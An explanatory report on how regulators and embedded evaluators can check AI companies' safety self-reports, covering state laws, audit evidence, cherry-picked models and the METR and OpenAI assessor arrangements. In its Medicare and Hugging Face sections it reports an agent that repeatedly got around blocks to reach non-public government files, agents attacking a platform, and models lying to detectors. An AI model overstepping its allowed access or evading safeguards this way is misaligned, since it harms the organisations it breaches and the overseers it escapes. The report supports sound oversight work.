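| Risk report | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence given | Whether the company left evidence out |
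| Incident notice | Details that the affected party can confirm | How many other incidents there were |

Statements about internal practice are often the most important and the hardest to check. California's attorney general says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), which nobody could have learned from its earlier assurances.

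### Who verifies the reports, and with what penalty

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are at immediate risk, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It does not require an independent audit.

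The definition of an incident limits what the state learns. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an independent audit every year, with rules on auditors' access and publication of the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the campaign group Transparency Coalition. The table compares these laws with the EU's rules for general-purpose models and with the White House Accord, a set of commitments that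 major AI companies made in September 2026.

| Law or agreement | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State oversight office; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
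| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor, every year | None listed in the Transparency Coalition's summary | Signed in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Outside assessor hired by the company | None | Voluntary |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European maximum is at least 3%. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a provider for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests.

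For our lender, by contrast, the company that supplies the model will normally assess its own compliance, even though the AI Act classes the scoring of people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

An outside assessor helps only if the assessor is competent and independent. The Accord asks companies to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders judge whether those controls work, with an independent board committee overseeing the response. But Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or agree on a scope that excludes its main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules,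 but the omissions she describes are real.

Some states are moving to regulate AI auditors. California's AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering an audit. A companion law, SB 813, starts work on standards for auditors, and Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. Some members of Congress have proposed making independent security audits compulsory for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

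### How accurate self-reports are

Tax returns provide some of the best evidence on self-reporting. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. Random selection matters because tax inspectors normally pick suspicious returns, and audits of those alone would exaggerate the amount of cheating.

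The audits found that taxpayers failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that an employer, a bank or another third party had also reported. For income that no third party reported, the figure was about 40%. Overall evasion was still only around 2%, because third parties report about 95% of income in Denmark.

The next year, the authority sent letters warning some taxpayers that it would certainly audit them, and others that it would audit half the people who received the same letter. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income, but had almost no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was little cheating to deter.

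The researchers found that whether the authority had independent information explained evasion far better than the taxpayers' personal characteristics did. This suggests that the gap does not arise mainly because different kinds of people earn the two kinds of income. The 40% figure does not carry over to AI companies, which differ from individual taxpayers in their incentives and in how closely journalists watch them. However, most of what AI companies say about their internal safety resembles income that only the taxpayer reports.

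#### Employers in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, companies decide for themselves whether a reporting duty applies to them. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the results, including the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, but the law doesn't set a passing score.

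In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 13 of the required notices to candidates and 18 bias audits, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer with no posted audit might be breaking the law or might not use a tool that the law covers. The researchers could not tell which, so the study doesn't give a rate of compliance.

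An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it, since the figure could help rejected candidates sue. Not publishing risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, with each day counted as a separate violation.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Candidates rarely know that a tool has screened them or that the employer should have published an audit of it, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. A review by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations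 among the same companies.

#### Voluntary commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including to test models before release and protect their weights from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was just over half the points, and the highest-scoring company, OpenAI, got 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

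The researchers scored companies' public disclosures. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets zero, and one that describes poor security convincingly may do well. The scores are therefore good evidence that many companies did not show they had kept their promises, but weaker evidence that those companies had broken them.

### Reporting only the most convenient model

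A report can also mislead when every statement in it is true. For example, our lender could train fifty models and report only the one with the narrowest gap, describing it accurately.

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou et al.) sets out how much a company has to disclose before an auditor can detect either this "soft" manipulation or direct edits to a finished model. Each row adds to what the auditor had in the row above.

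| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model chosen from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and the model's outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Also the chance to query the model | Passes | Passes |
| Also the training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| Also a search plan filed in advance | Caught | Caught |

The table comes from reasoning about what each kind of evidence can reveal, not from tests on auditors. The last row assumes a specific plan, since a plan to "try standard methods and keep the best model" would permit almost any choice.

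To find out how much a company could gain by choosing which model to use, the researchers trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models on each of four datasets. They kept the models whose prediction error was at most 1% higher than that of a model chosen in good faith, and counted the people for whom at least one of these models reversed the decision. In a second round, the models also had to do well on other accuracy measures and have an impact ratio that was not significantly worse.

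| Dataset | People | Reversible, one measure | Reversible, several measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loan applicants | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| German loan applicants | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| Criminal defendants (COMPAS) | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Census records, predicting income | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% |

The lender could not reverse all these decisions at once, because different reversals may require different models. The figures matter most in disputes about one person. If applicant 212 challenges her refusal, the lender could search for an equally accurate model that also refuses her and present it as confirmation.

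Choosing a model can also shift an overall figure. In another test, the researchers estimated how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was due to climate change. The model chosen in good faith gave 32%. By searching 3,200 candidates of similar accuracy, they could get anything from −11% to 48%. When they added the other measures, the range narrowed to between 1% and 32%, but a company being sued over its emissions could still choose a model that helped its case.

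Chou and colleagues also surveyed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in fields from credit scoring to forensic DNA analysis. Every field required some documentation, and most allowed a regulator or court to ask for code or data. No field required a search plan to be filed in advance. The researchers recommend these plans for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. The plans are less practical for a lender that updates its model every few months, so the researchers suggest that companies keep dated versions of their models, and that any dispute be settled using the version that made the original decision.

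### Late and drifting reports

A lender that reports every six months can also mislead by reporting old figures or choosing whichever definition of the gap looks best. Burnat and Davidson's simulation includes both methods. It follows a company through twelve reports, representing six years under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to report on content moderation twice a year. The researchers based some settings on published studies of platforms' reports, but the data are artificial.

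In the "drift" strategy, the company always uses a definition that makes its result look five percentage points better. An auditor that checks every third report against the true figure detects this at its first check, on the third report. In the "cherry-pick" strategy, the company makes five estimates each time and reports the highest, which adds about 4.5 points on average. The auditor detects this at around the fourth report on average, or about the fifth if it raises its threshold because four checks give four chances of a false alarm.

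Reporting old figures is harder to detect. A company that always reports the figure from two periods earlier is caught between the seventh and eighth reports on average, or at the tenth with the higher threshold. These averages count a company that is never caught as caught just after the last report. The true figure typically changes by about two points from one report to the next, and by just under three over two periods. The auditor allows about three points for chance, which is usually enough to hide the difference.

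In the simulation the true figure goes up as often as down, so delay doesn't help the company on average. But it does help a company whose system is getting steadily worse. Suppose our lender's gap widens by one point every six months and the lender always reports the figure from a year earlier. Every report then understates the gap by two points, and an auditor that allows three points for chance will never object.

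Shrinking the sample also leaves more people out of the figures. Burnat and Davidson multiply the size of each misstatement by the number of people it concerns. When the company overstates its result by five points and includes all 1,000 people in each report, the total for the eight unaudited reports is 400. If it includes only 100 people, that total falls to 39, but the people left out of all twelve reports account for 534, and nobody measures what happens to them. A minimum sample size exposes the company but does not recover the missing information about these people.

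Regulators can prevent some of this by fixing the definition, the period and the minimum sample before the first report. When an honest company has a good reason to change a definition, it can publish the figure under both the old and new definitions for a year, so readers can see how much of an improvement comes from the change.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public files on an Australian government website for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the model to research public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. The model was blocked repeatedly and found ways around the blocks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI said that the model had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no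 evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI discovered the incident in August while reviewing its training records after the attack on Hugging Face. It informed the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. Staff checked that inbox once a day and were used to hoaxes there. They took another five days to pass the report to the country's cyber security centre.

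On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, along with six reports. The reports did not include the Medicare incident, a more serious case that the company had discovered weeks earlier. The framework puts cases that affect another organisation on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, which would explain the omission. There are good reasons to let the victim fix a weakness before publicising it. The public found out about the incident later that month, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it.

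OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The company now informs the affected party straight away, even if it doesn't fully understand what happened. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

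The 84 days include two separate failures. Until August, OpenAI did not know what its model had done, so even a strict deadline for reporting known incidents would not have helped, and the remedy for that period is better monitoring. OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during training, which allowed it to notify New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. From August to 10 September, the company knew and did not tell the government. A deadline would have helped then, though SB 53's fifteen-day deadline would probably not have applied, because the incident caused no death or injury.

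Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The number of published incidents is therefore a minimum, and a sudden increase may mean only that companies have started looking.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Much of the suit concerns security, but several allegations concern reporting.

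California says that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, and that the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, that is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. According to The Vanguard USA, quoting CyberScoop, the state's complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The state argues that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face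 Hack* (2026).

OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to Myrow (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. He also said the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical report and the independent report the company had published, its stronger safeguards, and the new disclosure framework.

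No court has ruled on any of this. The count of 80 comes from OpenAI and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The two sides may also mean different things by "cooperation", since a company can brief an investigator several times without answering the investigator's questions.

The suit could resolve some of these questions, because a court can order the company to hand over internal records. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that this could lead to a fuller account of what happened. That can happen only if the parties don't settle first. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident.

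California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted the 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalty would be $400,000. A court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how the company tests its models would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalty.

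### The case for self-reports

A company can report a problem long before an auditor could find it. OpenAI notified New South Wales in less than 48 hours, while an annual audit might have found the breach months later, if at all. In the Medicare case, the government apparently first learned of the breach from the company's report, even though that report was slow.

Self-reports also take little extra work, because the company already has the records. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites, and its head of safeguards told the Sydney hearing that it had found none. At a minute each, even 100 million transcripts would take one person about 190 years to read, so no regulator could review them by hand, and giving it the transcripts would expose users' private conversations. But the finding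 is itself a self-report. To test it, a regulator could ask how the search worked, then plant a few known breaches among the transcripts and check whether the search finds them.

A required report also creates liability, because a prosecutor can compare a signed statement with the company's own records. This works best when the law requires specific facts, since a vague statement like "We apply appropriate safeguards" can hardly be false. A company that reports "Our agents reached the internet without permission four times last quarter" can be proven wrong, especially if it must also explain how it looked for such incidents.

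But liability can discourage candour. California's suit uses a figure that OpenAI gave the attorney general's office, and other companies may conclude that it is safer not to collect such figures. In a 1994 paper on self-reporting and law enforcement, the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed a lower penalty for offenders who come forward. Suppose a lender that has broken the rules faces a $20 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, so its expected loss is $2 million. If the fine for lenders that report themselves is slightly below $2 million, the lender is better off confessing. Breaking the rules still costs it almost as much as before, and the regulator can spend its time on companies that don't report themselves. The discount must not apply to a company that comes forward only because a journalist has already contacted it.

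### Whistleblower protection

Employees may know what a report leaves out. An engineer at our lender may have trained the forty-nine other models, and someone in compliance may remember when the company changed its definition of the gap. Whistleblower protection is meant to make them more willing to speak by limiting how their employer can retaliate.

Contracts can discourage employees from reporting problems. In June 2024, a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees said the company had used restrictive non-disparagement agreements to keep people from voicing concerns. Several current employees endorsed the group's open letter anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). The letter asked AI companies for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers.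 OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

The next month, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint over NDAs* reports that they also said staff had to waive the payments Congress created for people who report securities violations. If a company can enforce terms like these, a regulator may never learn that it has been misled.

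SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

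SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a false statement would have to rely on more general laws. It also covers a narrow range of concerns, so someone who had known about the Medicare incident in August might have struggled to show that reading health statistics without permission was a catastrophic danger.

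Even with good legal protection, an employee who reports their company may lose friends, promotions or a career in a small industry. Employees can also be mistaken, or see only part of what happened. A regulator should therefore treat an employee's report as a reason to check particular records against what the company said. California's Department of Justice has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, both in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and when it filed the suit. An employee who tells the department which test logs to request could save it months of argument over the subpoena.

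## Auditors working inside the company

An auditor working inside the company may find such test logs without a tip-off or a subpoena. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each began admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. They can see far more than a regulator who receives 400 answers from a lender. But the company invites them, and the terms they agree with it affect what the public learns.

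### What inside access adds

Records made before anyone expected an audit are especially valuable. The lender's staff write training logs, test results and emails to get their work done, and several people may hold copies. Anyone who wanted to falsify one of these records later would have to make it agree with the rest.

Such records can also reveal whether the lender trained fifty models and showed the regulator only the most convenient one. An embedded evaluator can start with the computing bill. If one training run takes 20 hours of computer time and the month's bill shows 1,000 hours, the team could have trained fifty models. But ordinary development also uses computer time, so the evaluator would then need the test results to see whether the team chose its final model for its accuracy or for its gap.

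Staff can point the evaluator to records that an outsider wouldn't know to ask for. "They help you find your blind spots," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Auditors also need to check what staff tell them. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR estimated from test scores and other internal data that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR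 considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Inside access also covers models that the company uses but has not released. Anthropic had estimated publicly that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR estimated 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. Someone looking only at the public models could still have argued that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems).

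Some of these advantages fade. Once the lender's staff know that an evaluator reads their messages, they may discuss awkward matters by phone, making older messages more informative than new ones. The evaluator also depends on the company to say which systems exist, though a computing bill or a conversation with an engineer may reveal one that the company left out.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, so in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ in what the auditor examines and how much the auditor accepts without checking.

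| Level | What the auditor examines | Reliance on the company's word | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavy | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions left | Not yet feasible |
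| AAL-4 | The same range, with the strongest checks | The auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

An auditor who wants to know how many models our lender trained might have to accept the lender's answer at the first level. At the second, the auditor could compare that answer with training logs and interviews. At the fourth, the auditor would also have to rule out a second set of computers that doesn't appear in any log, which would require something like the network monitoring that Cankaya proposes.

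METR's work inside Anthropic looks like a step towards the second level. Both levels that require strong protection against a deceitful company still need research, so even an evaluator working inside a company relies partly on its good faith. The levels also rank audits without giving the probability that an audit at any level would catch a company that lied.

Brundage and colleagues add that an audit's conclusions should expire. A finding can become misleading within days if the company changes the model or its surrounding software, so the auditor should state the conditions under which the finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions no longer apply. An embedded evaluator is in a good position to notice such changes while the placement lasts.

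### How much a model's internals reveal

Goyal and colleagues found that seeing a model's internals was decisive for spotting swapped answers, and their detailed results show how deep into the model an auditor has to see. They audited small neural networks that each read five numbers about a case and answer yes or no. They trained a detector to judge whether a reported response belonged to the case in the query.

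The method makes the swaps hard to spot. If the lender's model refuses applicant 212, the method finds the most similar applicant whom the model approves with about the same confidence, and reports that applicant's response as applicant 212's. The detector was given equal numbers of honest and swapped responses.

The researchers scored the detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A neural network computes its answer in stages called hidden layers. The researchers revealed these layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the answer.

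| What the detector sees | Average effect on AUROC |
|---|---|
| The yes-or-no decision | About 0.50, no better than guessing |
| Also the raw score behind the decision | +0.08 |
| Also the last hidden layer | +0.06 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | Almost nothing |
| Also the first hidden layer | +0.05 |

When auditors saw only a model's decisions, neither more queries nor a larger detector helped. More queries did help when auditors had deeper access, up to about 100 per model. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps details about the applicant that later layers discard, and those details may not match the applicant in the query.

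The gains add up to an average score of about 0.69, which is modest. If suspicion scores for honest and swapped responses follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that score that wrongly flags 5% of honest answers would catch only about 17% of false ones. In our lender's audit, it would flag about two of the ten false answers and about 20 honest ones. The average includes detectors with very little data, and those with more data did better. Still, a flag from such a detector justifies rechecking an answer but doesn't prove that it is false.

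An evaluator who has the model can re-run the queries and find every swapped answer, provided it is the same model the company is using, so they don't need a detector. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to a model's weights, which they name as a next step. Their results matter most where a company will share some internal signals but won't give evaluators the model.

They also tested lie detectors on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In these tests the model is lying, and the company may not know. Access to one hidden layer raised the detectors' score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the detectors scored slightly higher (0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90).

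But the detectors had learned to recognise one kind of lie, told by models instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. For some kinds, deeper access made the results worse. An evaluator with excellent access can therefore still miss a kind of deception that nobody has trained a detector to recognise.

### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

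Outside testers used to have little control over what became public. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said that results from testing before a release were confidential or needed its approval before they could be published. It published excerpts from testers' reports in its system cards and made the final decision about what went into them.

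On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let embedded evaluators into the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise and spoke of "employee-like access". Both companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more open as they went on, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

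Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Most of what is known about the terms of OpenAI's agreements comes from its own announcement and Apollo's, both of which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

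| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff, with company laptops and office space | Six from Apollo; numbers for the others not reported |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams can use | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records, according to the task |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx |
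| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo |
| Payment | METR accepts none | METR accepts none; terms for the others not reported |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories; METR can dispute a redaction in public | Confidential information, which may include the evidence for a finding; Apollo can explain the effect |
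| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents and practices | Apollo will publish two reports, with limits on what it can use from conversations |

Anthropic has three tiers of terms for evaluators, and METR's are the most generous. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could therefore block publication of an unwelcome review of one of the most serious dangers, though it says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

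Each assessor at OpenAI has its own task. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and can choose what to prioritise within that run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI applies to its models late in training. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

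A fixed task lets an assessor study a subject in depth within a few months, but it also excludes other subjects from the start. None of Apollo's four claims covers how quickly OpenAI notifies the victims when its models break into something, although its delay in doing so was the company's worst failure in the Medicare case.

#### What an evaluator can do with a conversation

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It must either confirm the claim independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs, or get OpenAI to formally attest that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

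The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and engineers' mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over any fact that isn't recorded. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined an attestation can't tell whether the engineer was wrong or the company wanted to avoid embarrassment. The safeguard works better if Apollo can check the logs, which is one reason to combine interviews with access to records.

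### Redaction in METR's report on Anthropic

METR published its findings on AI-accelerated research at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The project was separate from the embedded arrangement and had begun before it. It also gave Anthropic broader redaction rights, which covered any non-public information. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also removed METR's detailed description of the data it had seen, leaving only a summary.

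The summary, as Mowshowitz quotes it, lists scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing use, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The agreed scope of the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information from METR altogether.

The main conclusion survived. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI and reported no evidence of an obstacle that would halt further progress in the next 12 months. Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind the finding about obstacles, and METR was not confident in that finding because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

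Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

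That is a serious reason, but a company could give the same reason for removing evidence it merely found awkward, and outsiders could not tell the difference. It is also not obvious whether removing the evidence would serve Anthropic's interests in this case, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress might attract investors as well as alarm regulators.

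METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and say whether a finding depended on it, which lets readers see which conclusions they are taking on trust. METR's record gives them some grounds for that trust. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) judged that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. METR (2026) then publicly criticised Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research in its February 2026 report, and expected the company to revise the text. For the follow-up, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR could draw on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

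An evaluator that has publicly contradicted its host company is more believable when it later agrees with the company. Still, METR acknowledges that readers of the November report have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving company boards and, in some cases, regulators the unredacted reports that the public can't read. The evaluator could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the full report on the day the redacted version appears. A court or Congress that later obtained the full report could use the commitment to check whether anyone had changed the text since.

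### Criticisms of OpenAI's programme

Critics inside and outside OpenAI say the company has delivered less than Altman promised in September. Their main objections, according to Boise State Public Radio, concern the assessors' narrow scopes and limited access. Von Arx said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and pointed out that none has access to Slack, where staff discuss their work with one another. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before any substantive conversation.

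Requiring prior approval can deter staff from talking even if OpenAI approves everyone it is asked about, because an engineer who knows something damaging would have to let the company know that she wanted to talk. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* notes that METR had proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews would remove that deterrent.

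OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on assurance, said that it was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. These replies answer part of the criticism, but OpenAI did not claim in them that the assessors have the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but concludes that the programme falls short of the pledge.

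Before announcing the programme, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's words about employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

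The public radio report includes OpenAI's defence of the programme but no explanation from the company for the dismissals. The researchers raised concerns about the programme, but this doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed them for doing so. Whatever the reason, outside evaluators lost a contact who knew the systems and their history, and remaining staff may wonder whether helping an evaluator is good for their careers.

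Evaluators can also grow too close to their hosts. They share an office with the people whose work they judge, come to like some of them, and may hope to work there one day. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its supervision from David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, who found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. METR also lacks the legal powers of bank examiners, and Anthropic chose METR, while banks don't choose who employs their examiners.

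Both companies have tried to limit this problem. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent of the company, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. OpenAI says it will work with several independent organisations that take different approaches. Of its four assessors, Goodfire perhaps has the closest ties to OpenAI. According to The Information, as cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

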